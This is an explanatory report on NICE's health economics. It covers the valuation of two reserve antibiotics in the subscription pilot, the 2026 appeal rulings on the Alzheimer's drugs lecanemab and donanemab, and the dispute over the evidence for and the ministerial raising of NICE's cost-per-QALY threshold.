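| Complicated urinary tract infection | 85.4% | 61.0% | 24.4 | 19.9 |

The exclusion is defensible, because an effective antibiotic should not lower a patient's chances and the two experts may have misread the screen. However, it removed only experts whose answers made effective treatment look harmful, so it was bound to increase the estimated benefit. The estimate for hospital-acquired pneumonia more than doubled, which readers can see because the analysts published both sets of results.

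The pooled distributions were very wide. For the two kinds of pneumonia combined, the 95% interval for survival ran from 23% to 89% with an effective drug, and from 9% to 73% without one.

The analysts could check only the experts' estimates of length of stay against outside data. The experts expected pneumonia patients to stay about 20 days with an effective drug and 24 without. An unpublished study from Shionogi had found an average of 47 days, counted from admission. The analysts subtracted the likely time before treatment, got 25 to 34 days, and called the estimates comparable, although both of the experts' figures fall below that range. A second British study, with a median of 24 days, was closer to the experts' figures. The analysts had no similar check on survival, the main thing they had needed experts to estimate.

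### From one patient to twenty years of patients

The analysts applied the survival estimates at the point in the model where a doctor has the laboratory results and chooses a drug. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia caused by Enterobacterales with the enzymes. By their main figures, 91 could take an existing antibiotic that is fairly safe for the kidneys. Another 7 could take only colistin or an aminoglycoside, antibiotics that can harm the kidneys. The last 2 would have no effective option and receive a mixture of drugs in the hope that something helped.

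Cefiderocol should work for 67% of these last 2 patients, or 1.3 people. It would raise their chance of surviving 30 days from about 38% to 58%:

2 × 0.67 × (0.58 − 0.38) = 0.27 extra survivors per 100 patients

It would also spare four or five of the other 7 patients from the more toxic drugs. An estimated 45% of people who take those drugs suffer acute kidney injury, which can kill them or leave them with lasting kidney disease. The benefit averages only 0.02 QALYs per patient across all 100 patients.

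For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another bacterium that can make the enzymes, the benefit was 0.15 QALYs, because an estimated 71% of patients could take only the more toxic drugs. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 0% to 100%.

Patients who needed treatment before any results arrived also gained about 0.15 QALYs. *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials* (Woods, Kearns and Schmitt, 2025) explains why the gains were so modest for such dangerous infections. Few bacteria resist every existing drug, so most of the benefit came from avoiding side effects. The patients also tended to be old and have other illnesses, and those who recovered did not have long to live. The elicited survival figures came from the most formal procedure in the evaluation, but they probably shaped only a small part of the total.

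The number of patients mattered far more. National laboratory records showed the type of sample each hospital sent, but not where the infection was. Public Health England left sputum out of its pneumonia count and women's urine out of its count of complicated urinary infections, which gave an estimate of about 600 eligible patients a year for cefiderocol. The analysts' clinical advisers sorted the samples differently and estimated 1,300.

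The analysts projected these numbers over twenty years. They considered modelling how resistant bacteria spread from person to person, but did not think it feasible in a nine-month project, so they extended past trends. In one scenario growth continued, and in the other it gradually levelled off. They also tested scenarios in which resistance to the new drugs reached 1%, 5% or 10% after twenty years. They then added other infections for which they had no separate estimates, assuming, for example, that a patient with a bloodstream infection would gain as much as one with pneumonia.

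Harnan, Kearns and Scope (2024), in *Ceftazidime with avibactam for treating severe aerobic Gram-negative bacterial infections*, carried out the companion evaluation. The results for both drugs over twenty years were:

| Who sorted the samples | Growth in infections | Cefiderocol: patients | Cefiderocol: QALYs | Ceftazidime-avibactam: patients | Ceftazidime-avibactam: QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
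| Public Health England | Levels off | 8,671 | 896–1,093 | 5,287 | 531–673 |
| Public Health England | Continues | 13,488 | 1,291–1,625 | 11,742 | 1,026–1,390 |
| Clinical advisers | Levels off | 16,669 | 2,064–2,499 | 9,056 | 892–1,134 |
| Clinical advisers | Continues | 24,969 | 2,861–3,559 | 20,112 | 1,719–2,342 |

Woods and colleagues did not choose between these versions. They calculated that, at £20,000 per QALY, the most the NHS could pay for cefiderocol was between £18 million and £71 million. When they also varied the assumptions about individual patients, the range widened to between 419 and 4,864 QALYs, or about £8 million to £97 million at the same rate.

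### How 5,400 QALYs became 16,200

The committee had 18 members, 12 from other NICE committees and 6 specialists in infectious disease. It preferred the clinical advisers' count, continued growth and 5% resistance. It also asked for a new assumption that 20% of patients could not take colistin or an aminoglycoside, even if nothing else worked, because of the danger to their kidneys. The analysts' own advisers had thought this group was small, and there were no data to show its size. With these choices, the model gave about 5,400 QALYs for cefiderocol and 3,700 for ceftazidime-avibactam.

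The committee then made two further adjustments for cefiderocol:

5,400 × 2 = 10,800

10,800 × 1.5 = 16,200

The committee doubled the figure because it believed the analysts had missed at least half the patients who would benefit, including some people with weakened immune systems, cystic fibrosis or burns. It could not confirm this from records of actual use, which it concluded were unreliable. A shortage of another antibiotic had increased the use of cefiderocol, while the drug's newness may have reduced it.

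The committee added the 50% for benefits that it thought the model had left out or undercounted. It doubted the analysts' assumptions that resistance to older antibiotics would stay constant and that *Pseudomonas* infections would not become more common. It also thought that cefiderocol would let more operations and cancer treatments go ahead, reduce reliance on any single drug, and act as insurance against an outbreak that nothing else could treat. NICE acknowledges that the committee had no basis for working out how much extra the NHS would pay for such insurance. For ceftazidime-avibactam, similar reasoning raised the total from 3,700 to 8,800 QALYs.

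In their 2025 article, Woods and colleagues object that the model already included several of the benefits said to be missing. Cefiderocol's effect on dialysis seems to be an example. The committee mentioned the hospital resources this would free, but the analysts had already counted the costs of kidney injury and converted the savings into QALYs. Woods and colleagues are defending their own work, but the objection looks sound. The committee tripled the estimate, and nobody has shown how much of the increase was double counting.

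When the experts estimated the survival figures in the elicitation, they had training, gave ranges and answered separately, and the analysts published the pooled distributions. The two multipliers affected the result much more, but they came out of a committee discussion, and the guidance gives neither a range for them nor a record of how much members disagreed. NICE did publish the arithmetic and the reasons, which is considerably better than publishing a single unexplained total, because anyone can see where judgement replaced the model.

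The committee then assigned at least 60% of the twenty-year benefit to the ten-year contract, because other drugs deliver about that share of their benefits in their first ten years on the market. This gave a minimum of 970 QALYs a year for cefiderocol, worth £19.4 million at £20,000 each and well above the £10 million cap. The same calculation with the unadjusted 5,400 QALYs gives about £6.5 million, which is below the cap. Doubling the number of patients raises the value to £13 million, so the extra 50% could not have changed a payment at the cap. But the committee thought any share up to 100% reasonable, and at 100% even the unadjusted estimate would have exceeded £10 million.

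### From QALYs to points

At the workshops in July and August 2022, companies, academics, clinicians and committee members praised the project but doubted that anyone could repeat it routinely. NICE, NHS England and DHSC concluded that doing so would require better surveillance and methods, and years of research. Other countries would also have to join in, because England's payments alone are too small to persuade companies to develop antibiotics, though many countries have fewer health economists than England.

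Participants raised two other problems. Companies could not appeal against the committee's decision, although they can in an ordinary NICE appraisal. The model also multiplied the benefit per patient by the number of patients, so a drug's value rose the more doctors used it, which conflicts with a policy of holding it in reserve. *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England* surveyed 235 specialists and found that 70% welcomed the new payments, but respondents also reported using more cefiderocol since the payments began.

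Some participants suggested dropping QALYs and scoring each antibiotic against a list of criteria, like the one officials had used in the competition to choose the two drugs. That list included unmet clinical need, novelty and the reliability of the company's supply. NICE and NHS England later took up the idea. In the next version of the scheme, the points an antibiotic earns on clinical criteria determine the payment.

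Woods and colleagues agree that the pilot took too much work, but they would have simplified the model instead. In their proposal, experts would review the evidence on where doctors would use a drug, how many patients they would treat, how much better it is than existing drugs and how patients take it. The experts would then agree on likely values through discussion or structured elicitation, and an analyst would enter these in a simple model that anyone could inspect. Much of the model could be reused. For instance, the same estimate of how susceptibility affects survival in pneumonia could be used for every new pneumonia drug. Companies could also run the model when deciding whether to continue developing a drug.

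Their main criticism of points is that novelty and unmet need do not translate clearly into better health. A scoring panel also has to judge how much a drug helps, with as little evidence as the modellers had. This is true, but the pilot offers some support for a cruder method. With a cap of £10 million a year, officials mainly needed to know whether a drug was worth more or less than that, and precision above the cap made no difference. But NHS England cannot use points alone to judge whether £10 million is too much. Somebody still has to estimate whether the drug brings more than the 500 QALYs that the money would provide elsewhere.

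## The Alzheimer's drug appeals of 2026

Lecanemab and donanemab clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. They modestly slow the disease in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In June 2025, NICE refused for the third time to recommend either drug. Its announcement, *The benefits of Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab remain too small*, reports the committee's view that the drugs do too little good to justify their cost to the NHS.

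Eisai, which makes lecanemab, and Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, both used a right to appeal that the companies in the antibiotics pilot did not have. In March 2026, an appeal panel sent both drugs back to the committee.

### The right of appeal

The law allows an appeal against NICE's final draft guidance on two grounds. The first is that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, and the second is that its recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence submitted to it. A company cannot win by producing a new trial, because the committee did not have that evidence. It also cannot win just by showing that another committee might have decided differently.

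Companies, patient groups and other consultees have 15 working days to appeal. One of NICE's non-executive directors first checks whether each complaint could fall within the grounds for appeal. Complaints that pass go to a panel of five, four of them independent of NICE. The same panel heard both Alzheimer's appeals, on consecutive days in January 2026. Its members were a chair, a non-executive director of NICE, and one representative each from industry, the health service and the public. NICE's staff and two members of the committee answered questions, and anyone could watch online.

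### Four working days to check a cost

Both drugs go into a vein through a drip. The NHS does not yet have a service for giving them, so the committee had to estimate what each infusion would cost. Lilly proposed £207.39, the cost of a simple chemotherapy infusion, and Eisai also based its estimate on chemotherapy. NHS England first proposed about £500 and later £432, based on standard prices for other treatments it considered similar.

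The difference matters because patients need many infusions. Someone who has donanemab every four weeks for a year receives 13:

13 × (£432 − £207.39) = £2,920

At £30,000 per QALY, the drug would have to add about another 0.1 QALYs to justify that sum.

Eisai asked for the basis of NHS England's figure during both consultations on the draft guidance, according to the panel's ruling in the first appeal, NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026). At its second meeting, the committee could not decide which estimate to use. NHS England's explanation and a workbook of the codes that the NHS uses to price treatments reached the companies four working days before the third meeting, in May 2025, where the committee adopted £432.

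NICE's staff defended the timing. They said the document only explained an existing estimate, that companies normally see committee papers about five working days before a meeting, and that neither company had asked for a postponement. NICE had passed on the document as soon as it arrived and could not make NHS England provide it earlier. The external assessment group had received it at the same time and had not commented, partly because it thought NHS England's pricing team knew more about the subject.

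The panel agreed that four days was not unfair in itself. But the committee was undecided before it received the document and made up its mind afterwards, so the panel considered the document decisive. It ruled that both companies should have had time to respond in full, even if that meant rearranging the meeting.

NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), the ruling in the second appeal, records Lilly's account of what a full response involved. After the meeting, the company hired specialists in NHS cost codes, who needed 58 hours, more than seven working days for one person. Lilly said the specialists found that NHS England had used some inappropriate codes and counted inflation twice.

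NICE also pointed out that neither side's infusion cost would have produced an acceptable ICER. Eisai's lawyer replied that this had no bearing on whether the procedure was fair, and the panel upheld the complaint. The infusion cost also matters in practice, because a company whose drug is too expensive can offer a discount, and the discount it needs depends on the other costs in the model. Each extra £100 for an infusion leaves the NHS with £100 less to pay for the drug at the same ICER. An error can therefore change the price at which NICE would approve a drug, even if it doesn't change the decision to refuse it at the current price.

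### Measuring the health of carers

The second successful complaint concerned the EQ-5D questionnaire, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Someone who reports no problems in any of these five areas scores 1.

The reference case counts benefits to carers as well as patients. For a drug that delays dementia, the benefit to a carer depends on how much the carer's health worsens as the patient declines. If carers' health scores are almost the same at every stage, delaying the decline brings them almost no QALYs.

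The committee took its carer scores from GERAS, a large study that had used the EQ-5D. These scores fell only from 0.80 when the patient had mild disease to 0.76 when the disease was severe. Nick Fox, a professor of neurology who spoke for Lilly, told the panel that people with mild disease can often drive and look after themselves for much of the day, while people with severe disease may be incontinent, deluded, or mute and confined to bed. Yet 37.8% of carers reported perfect health when the patient had mild disease, and 38.6% did when the disease was severe.

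Lilly offered scores from vignettes, which are short descriptions of a carer's life at each stage of the disease. Members of the public valued the vignettes by time trade-off, which means they said how much shorter a life they would accept to avoid living in the state described. The scores fell by about 30% between mild and severe disease, and by a similar amount in the external assessment group's adjusted version.

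The committee accepted that the EQ-5D might underestimate the burden on carers. It kept the GERAS scores but applied them to 1.8 carers per patient. NICE said this was generous, because it gave every additional carer the full burden of the main one. The effect is easier to see if a drug is imagined to spare a carer one year of severe disease and replace it with a year of mild disease:

GERAS, one carer: 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 QALYs

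GERAS, 1.8 carers: 0.04 × 1.8 = 0.07 QALYs

A 30% fall, one carer: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 QALYs

Even with the multiplier, the committee's method gives less than a third of the benefit that a 30% fall implies for a single carer.

NICE's representatives argued that a company has to prove the EQ-5D unsuitable before using something else. They said Lilly had not shown that its vignettes followed the recommended methods, and that it should have considered other general questionnaires first. They also thought the people who valued the vignettes had counted matters beyond health, such as lost time and disrupted work.

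These are good reasons to be wary of the vignettes, but they do not make a fall of 0.04 believable. The panel asked whether the committee had examined the EQ-5D scores as critically as it had examined Lilly's. Will Sullivan, a committee member, answered that the committee did not need to scrutinise the EQ-5D itself because researchers had already validated it. Lilly's health economist objected that its designers had patients in mind, not carers.

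The panel upheld the complaint in both appeals. It called the committee's approach illogical because the committee knew that the scores greatly underestimated the effect on carers and had discretion to use another method. The panel did not think that multiplying by 1.8 had corrected the underestimate.

Under the ruling, using a standard method only partly protects a committee from criticism. NICE has good reason to make companies justify departing from the reference case, but the committee treated the companies' failure to prove their alternative as enough reason to keep a figure that few people at the hearing could defend.

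The sample may also be at fault. GERAS studied carers of people living in the community, and carers whose own health collapses may be more likely to move a relative into a care home. That would leave the healthier carers in the severe group. If so, even a better questionnaire would understate the fall in such a sample. The panel did not discuss this, and it did not tell the committee which scores to use instead.

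### Judgements the panel left to the committee

Eisai also complained that the committee had not adequately explained why it rejected the company's estimate of the infusion cost. Eisai had asked clinical staff what resources an infusion would need and added up the costs. NICE told the panel that Eisai had consulted only three people, that their answers varied considerably and that Eisai's account of its method was vague. The Medical Research Council's protocol for structured elicitation recommends at least five experts, although Eisai had not presented its exercise as structured elicitation.

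NHS England's figure also had a serious weakness. It was not itemised, and the panel acknowledged that the committee, the companies and the external assessment group could not fully check it. The panel nevertheless dismissed the complaint because the guidance explained the committee's choice well enough for a reader to understand it. The ground of unfairness required that explanation but did not cover whether the choice was a good one. The panel did suggest that the committee make its uncertainty clearer.

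This form of protection keeps the panel from becoming a second committee with less time and expertise than the first. It may seem weak, since a clear explanation can still be wrong. The successful complaint about the four working days also gave both companies another chance to challenge the same figure.

A more scientific dispute concerned how quickly lecanemab's effect wears off. Eisai linked the loss of benefit to the return of amyloid in the brain. The committee preferred the external assessment group's assumption, which depended on the time since treatment stopped. For a patient who stopped after 18 months, the full effect would last another year and then fade to nothing over four years, so the benefit would end six and a half years after treatment began. Eisai complained that the committee had assumed nine years for donanemab, a similar drug.

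The panel asked Eisai whether it thought the committee's conclusion was unreasonable or only disagreed with it. Eisai answered that various clinical experts supported its evidence, but it acknowledged uncertainty. The rate it used for amyloid's return came from a small study with limited follow-up. The two drugs' trials also had different rules for stopping treatment, and NICE said that only donanemab had follow-up evidence on waning. The panel concluded that the committee had carefully considered the data and their limits, and dismissed the complaint.

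The state of the evidence seems to explain why the panel treated waning differently from carers. Specialists disagreed about whether amyloid could stand in for a patient's symptoms, so the committee could reasonably choose either side. On carers, the panel found that published research, experts and carers themselves all supported the same conclusion. The second ground of appeal seems to let a committee choose among defensible estimates, but not keep one that it has good reason to think is badly wrong. Deciding which a committee has done still takes some judgement about the science.

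Eisai's complaint about a genetic test depended on whether the test's cost mattered enough to investigate closely. Patients need the test because lecanemab's licence excludes people who carry two copies of a particular gene variant. NHS England put the test's cost at £250, while Eisai had found a Scottish figure of £41.10. The committee accepted £250 without much investigation. Eisai had used the same figure itself until the third meeting, and the cost had very little effect on the ICER. The panel decided that the committee did not have to examine every discrepancy in depth.

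Eisai's lawyer warned that accepting NHS England's figures at face value would set a troubling precedent. She had a point, though the test was a poor example of it. The panel gave weight to NHS England's position as the main payer, and NHS England does know what it pays for services. But it also has a reason to be cautious about a new and expensive commitment, so its estimates deserve the same scrutiny as a company's when they affect the result.

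### Two further failures in the donanemab appraisal

Lilly won on four of its seven complaints, compared with two of seven for Eisai. Two of Lilly's successful complaints had no counterpart in Eisai's lecanemab appeal.

The first concerned long-term results from patients who had taken donanemab. Lilly submitted them before the third meeting, and the external assessment group criticised them. Nuha Brookfield, a physician at Lilly, told the panel that the company was forbidden to discuss the data at the meeting and that she had raised her hand many times. Ross Dent of NICE said that, as far as he knew, Lilly had not asked to speak. Another NICE staff member suggested that the chair might have been reluctant to discuss confidential data in public.

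The panel did not need to settle exactly what had happened. It thought the data could significantly affect the ICER, and found that Lilly had been unable to answer the criticism. In its view, the chair had a duty to invite comments on factual errors and had not done so.

The second concerned unpaid care. Lilly told the panel that care by family and friends accounts for half the total cost of dementia care and is worth nearly £21 billion a year in the UK. NICE's reference case excludes most of this, but Lilly had submitted an additional analysis that included it. NICE's staff argued that the manual allows such an analysis only for care that public services would otherwise provide.

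The panel read the manual more broadly, but its main objection was that neither the guidance nor the hearing showed that the committee had considered Lilly's analysis at all. It called this omission a failure of process, even if the committee would eventually have given the figures no weight.

| Complaint heard by the panel | Ground | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to check NHS England's infusion costs | Unfairness | Upheld | Upheld |
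| Inadequate reasons for rejecting the company's infusion cost | Unfairness | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| No chance to answer criticism of long-term data | Unfairness | Not heard | Upheld |
| No consideration of the analysis with unpaid care | Unfairness | Not heard | Upheld |
| Unclear line between health-related and other quality of life | Unfairness | Not heard | Dismissed |
| Unexplained and inconsistent treatment of disease progression | Unfairness | Dismissed | Not heard |
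| Use of the EQ-5D for carers | Unreasonableness | Upheld | Upheld |
| Unbalanced list of harms outside the model | Unreasonableness | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Assumptions about how the effect wanes | Unreasonableness | Dismissed | Not heard |
| Cost of the genetic test | Unreasonableness | Dismissed | Not heard |

The committee had listed two harms outside the model, "false hope" and pressure on other services, among the drugs' drawbacks. Both companies complained that nobody had tested these claims. The panel thought it reasonable for the guidance to record what stakeholders had said, and noted that the list had not materially affected the recommendation.

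### Back to the committee

The appeal panel cannot recommend a drug itself. It told the committee to reconsider the carer scores and let the companies respond properly on infusion costs. For donanemab, the committee also had to consider unpaid care and hear Lilly's answer on the long-term data. NICE has no further stage of appeal, but a company that still objects has three months from the final guidance to ask the High Court for permission to seek judicial review.

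NICE published the lecanemab ruling on 20 March 2026 and opened a new four-week consultation on 31 March. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab*, the head of the Alzheimer's Society welcomed the decision to reconsider the effect of dementia on unpaid carers. NICE had planned the committee's fourth meeting for 10 June, but it took place on 8 July.

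By the end of that month, the dispute had shifted to price. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reports that Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for commercial talks with NHS England, but Lilly had not yet. Details of the July meeting were still unpublished, so outsiders could not see what the committee had done about the carer scores.

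Neither drug had reached routine NHS use by the autumn. In late September, pharmaphorum's *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'* (2026) reported that patients could get them only on a private prescription. This was still the case on 9 November, according to BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a summary of a newspaper report. Cameron, a former prime minister, had joined 48 dementia specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated fund for dementia drugs.

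It took nine months to get a ruling on the appeals and more than a year to bring the drugs back before the committee. If NICE recommends them, some patients will have passed the mild stage while waiting. At the hearing, NICE defended its decision not to hold another consultation in 2025 partly on the grounds of speed and cost, but that consultation still took place in 2026. Postponing the May 2025 meeting by a few weeks might have avoided the complaint about infusion costs, though the companies would probably still have appealed over the carer scores.

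Spain dealt with the same companies' objections much faster. Diario de Navarra's *Indignación entre los enfermos de alzhéimer por el rechazo a financiar* (2026) reported in July that the health ministry and regional governments were refusing to pay for the two drugs. On 9 October, Redacción Médica's *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (2026) reported that the government commission on medicine prices had dismissed the companies' objections and left both drugs out of public coverage. The companies had an answer within about three months, but from a government commission rather than a panel made up mostly of outsiders.

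England's procedure is open to patient groups, but companies can use it more easily. The Alzheimer's Society, Alzheimer's Research UK and Dementia UK were all stakeholders in the lecanemab appraisal, yet the panel heard only the manufacturer's appeal. Lilly sent five people to its hearing, including a professor of neurology and the lawyer who had represented Eisai the day before. A small patient group would struggle to assemble such a team or pay for 58 hours of work on cost codes. Some of the disputed data were also confidential, so it was hard for anyone but the company to argue about them.

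People who would lose from a positive decision are in an even weaker position. If the NHS pays for a drug that is poor value, other patients lose treatment, but they do not know that they are the ones affected and have no organisation to appeal for them. NICE says the committee has to protect them. Andy Fox, a committee member, told the panel that the committee was reluctant to relax its threshold without clear evidence because it had to consider the health of others who would be harmed by a mistake. The committee had also received comments supporting its refusal, which NICE's staff described as very unusual.

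## Who sets NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold

Andy Fox told the Alzheimer's appeal panel that a mistake could harm other patients. His argument relied on an assumption about how much health the NHS loses elsewhere when it pays for a new drug. NICE did not base its threshold range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY on measurements, and the government raised the range in 2026 after a trade deal with the United States.

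### A range drawn from past decisions

The government did not give NICE an explicit threshold in 1999. Committees decided case by case, and in 2004 NICE formally adopted a range that reflected their decisions. DHSC's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), an impact assessment, calls the range a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

Adopting the range probably made committees more consistent. But their past decisions showed only what they had been willing to pay, not what other patients had lost. *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 2008 complaint by the House of Commons health committee that the range had no basis in empirical research and no direct link to the NHS budget. The MPs also thought it was higher than the threshold that primary care trusts used for treatments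 NICE had not assessed. These trusts were the local bodies that then paid for most NHS care, and some were already struggling to pay for what NICE recommended, while some companies and patient groups wanted NICE to be more generous.

NICE kept the range the same while prices rose, so the amount it offered for a QALY fell slightly each year in real terms.

### How Claxton and colleagues estimated the loss

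When NICE recommends an expensive drug, local managers have to find the money, and nobody records which patients lose out. An earlier team tried to find out by interviewing public health directors at six trusts. The directors could easily list the services they had started or dropped but had seldom considered cost-effectiveness, and the researchers concluded that they could not derive a threshold this way.

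Claxton and colleagues instead compared spending and deaths across all 152 trusts. The NHS divides its spending into 23 categories, such as cancer and mental health. The team first estimated how spending in each category changes when a trust's total budget changes. For 11 categories, they could then estimate how spending affects deaths.

Directly comparing areas' spending and death rates would have misled the team, because areas with sicker people receive more money, so high spending can go with high mortality even if the money saves lives. The team adjusted for local need and used instrumental variables, which were socioeconomic characteristics that predict an area's spending. They assumed that these characteristics affect its death rate only through that spending. This is a demanding assumption because poverty harms health in many ways. The models passed the relevant statistical tests,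 but the team acknowledged that some doubt remained.

Figures for cancer from a later study by the same group, which used 2012 data, show how the two estimates combine. A 1% larger budget raised cancer spending by about 1.03%, and each extra 1% of cancer spending reduced the years of life lost to cancer by about 0.36%:

1.03 × 0.36 = 0.37% fewer years of life lost to cancer

The 2015 study put the cost of preventing one death at £105,872. The team assumed that people saved in this way then face the same risk of death as others of their age and sex, which gives them about 4.5 more years on average:

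£105,872 ÷ 4.5 = about £23,500 per year of life

Few of those years are in full health, so the cost per QALY from preventing deaths was higher, at about £28,000. But much NHS care relieves illness without preventing a death. The NHS had no routine data on this benefit, so the team assumed that spending reduces the burden of illness by the same proportion as it reduces early death. They also applied the average effect to the 12 categories in which they could not measure an effect on deaths. Adding these benefits lowered the estimate to £12,936 per QALY.

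At that price, if the NHS paid for the £15,000 drug from the first section, which adds half a QALY, other patients would lose 1.16 QALYs. Claxton and colleagues also calculated how other patients would have been affected if the NHS had paid for ranibizumab, an eye drug, in diabetic patients before the manufacturer agreed a discount. The NHS would have spent up to £80 million a year on it, and other patients would have lost 6,184 QALYs, with 411 additional deaths.

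### The dispute over £12,936

Claxton and colleagues calculated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, point out that these probabilities cover only statistical error in the estimated effects. The calculation treats the assumptions in the later steps as correct, and they matter a great deal.

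| What the York team assumed | Alternative | Effect on cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated changes in spending should be scaled up to match the full change in the budget | No scaling | £12,936 becomes £18,317 |
| Preventing a death adds 4.5 years of life | It adds 2 years | £12,936 becomes £29,314 |
| Spending reduces illness in proportion to its effect on deaths | It reduces illness half as much | £14,410 (from the later study) becomes £22,497 |

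The last row has such a large effect because nobody measured most of the estimated benefit. In the later study, £10 million bought 694 QALYs, of which 500 came from improvements in quality of life unrelated to preventing deaths. If the true number of those is 250, the total falls to 444 and the cost per QALY rises to about £22,500. Zamora and Towse suspect that the NHS is better at preventing deaths than at relieving illness, partly because it gives deaths priority and does not routinely measure quality of life. They find that several reasonable sets of assumptions put the cost per QALY between £20,000 and £30,000, but do not claim to know the right figure.

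Towse works at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), which receives funding from the drug industry's trade association. Three OHE researchers, Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex, had earlier argued against lowering the threshold in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, although they called the York work an excellent attempt at a difficult question. Several of the York researchers have also done paid work for drug companies.

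Soares, Sculpher and Claxton, who had all worked on the 2015 study, gave the York team's reply in *Health Opportunity Costs* (2020). They used structured expert elicitation, asking 28 clinicians and 25 people from policy organisations about the uncertain assumptions. On average, the experts expected spending to reduce illness by proportionally more than it reduces deaths, and the benefits to continue for years. Both beliefs imply that £12,936 is too high.

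This support is weaker than it first appears. For heart and circulatory disease, the clinicians' pooled estimate was that the proportional reduction in the total burden of disease from spending is 2.9 times the proportional reduction in deaths. But the 80% interval ran from 0.3 to 6.6, and the most likely value was 0.3. The 2.9 is an average, and it was high because the fitted curve had a long upper tail. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that another type of curve would have given lower averages, though they say it would not have changed their overall conclusions. For about half of the answers, the experts were unsure that they had expressed their views accurately.

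Zamora and Towse also object to how the exercise treated time. A drug that lowers blood pressure this year may prevent a death in three years, and the experts counted such later benefits. But some of the deaths avoided this year result from treatment three years ago, and the York model attributes them to this year's spending. Adding the future benefits without subtracting the past ones exaggerates what the money achieves. The objection seems right, although if spending changes slowly, the past and future benefits may roughly cancel, which would leave the original estimate about the same.

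The health department appears to have adopted £15,000 per QALY for projects other than health technology assessment, based on the York work of Claxton and colleagues, according to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, a comparison of how government departments value life and health.

Most of the critics' figures fall inside NICE's old range, so even these gave little reason to raise it. Inflation is a better argument, because the estimate of £12,936 per QALY is in 2008 prices. But the cost of a QALY does not have to rise with prices or budgets, because the NHS can become more productive. Claxton and colleagues found that spending rose by 6% between 2007 and 2008 while their estimate fell by 5%, although they warn against reading much into a single year.

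### The medicines deal and the new range

On 1 December 2025, the government announced that British drug exports to the United States would face no tariffs, and that it would spend about 25% more on innovative medicines. According to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the tariff promise lasts at least three years. NICE's threshold range would rise to £25,000–£35,000.

Ministers had no legal power to change the range. Eight days later, they opened a five-week consultation on giving themselves that power and on removing NICE's duty to consult about changes that followed from a ministerial direction. They had already announced the figure they wanted, but none of the three multiple-choice questions asked about it, or asked directly whether ministers should have the power at all. The first asked whether the power should be limited to the threshold, and 57% of the 203 respondents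 opposed that limit. According to the government's response, DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), many of them opposed any such power, while some companies wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. Seventy-six per cent opposed the change to the duty to consult.

The government went ahead but dropped its original proposal to cover NICE's other guidance, limiting the power to appraisals of medicines and other technologies and to a separate programme for very rare diseases. It put the regulations before Parliament on 3 March 2026 under a procedure that needs no vote in favour. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a House of Lords committee drew special attention to them because of the explanatory material. The new range took effect on 1 April. NICE had planned to pause appraisals of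 drugs that failed under the old range but might pass under the new one.

NICE expected to recommend three to five more medicines, or new uses of existing ones, each year. Estimates of the cost vary. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government had budgeted for annual spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion by 2028/29. Wes Streeting, the health secretary at the time of the deal, suggested about £1 billion. Claxton expected the higher threshold alone to cost about £5 billion once its effects had built up, and more after a planned cut in drug companies' rebates to the NHS.

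These are large sums for three to five medicines. A higher threshold also lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. For a drug that adds half a QALY, the extra cost allowed at the top of the range rises from £15,000 to £17,500. The patient gains nothing from the additional £2,500. Spent on other patients at £12,936 per QALY, it would have produced about 0.19 QALYs.

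### Whether ministers should decide

In DHSC's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, the government argues that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that elected politicians should make that choice. They can also weigh factors outside NICE's remit, such as exports, investment and economic growth. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive at the time, agreed that the government should decide the level of health spending in a tax-funded service. OHE also thought ministers arguably should set the threshold, but it asked whether any evidence supported the new figure and called for a regular process to provide such evidence.

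The strength of this argument depends on what the threshold means. Claxton and colleagues consider the possibility that it should reflect how much society values health. Call that value v and apply it to the health gained and the health lost:

Net value = v × extra QALYs − v × (extra cost ÷ threshold)

Because v multiplies both terms, a drug that reduces total health does so no matter how highly society values a QALY. The value of health can help decide how large the NHS budget should be, but once the budget is fixed, how much health a new drug displaces is a question of fact.

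A minister can still legitimately decide that a tariff agreement is worth some loss of health, but voters cannot judge that political choice unless someone estimates the loss. The impact assessment gave no figure for costs or benefits, on the grounds that any effects would come from using the power rather than from creating it. This was formally correct, but ministers had already announced how they would use the power.

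The people who would lose out were therefore easy to overlook. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the losers would be "every other NHS patient". Streeting said the government would not cut services to pay for the deal. The money was to come from planned growth in the health budget, but as Wilson pointed out, the NHS could have spent it on something else. York research cited in a Bangor University article suggests that £3 billion spent on public health would produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as the same sum spent on treatment.

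In November 2026, the industry's trade association published an early estimate of the benefits, which Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. Nobody seems to have published a matching estimate of how many patients lose out.

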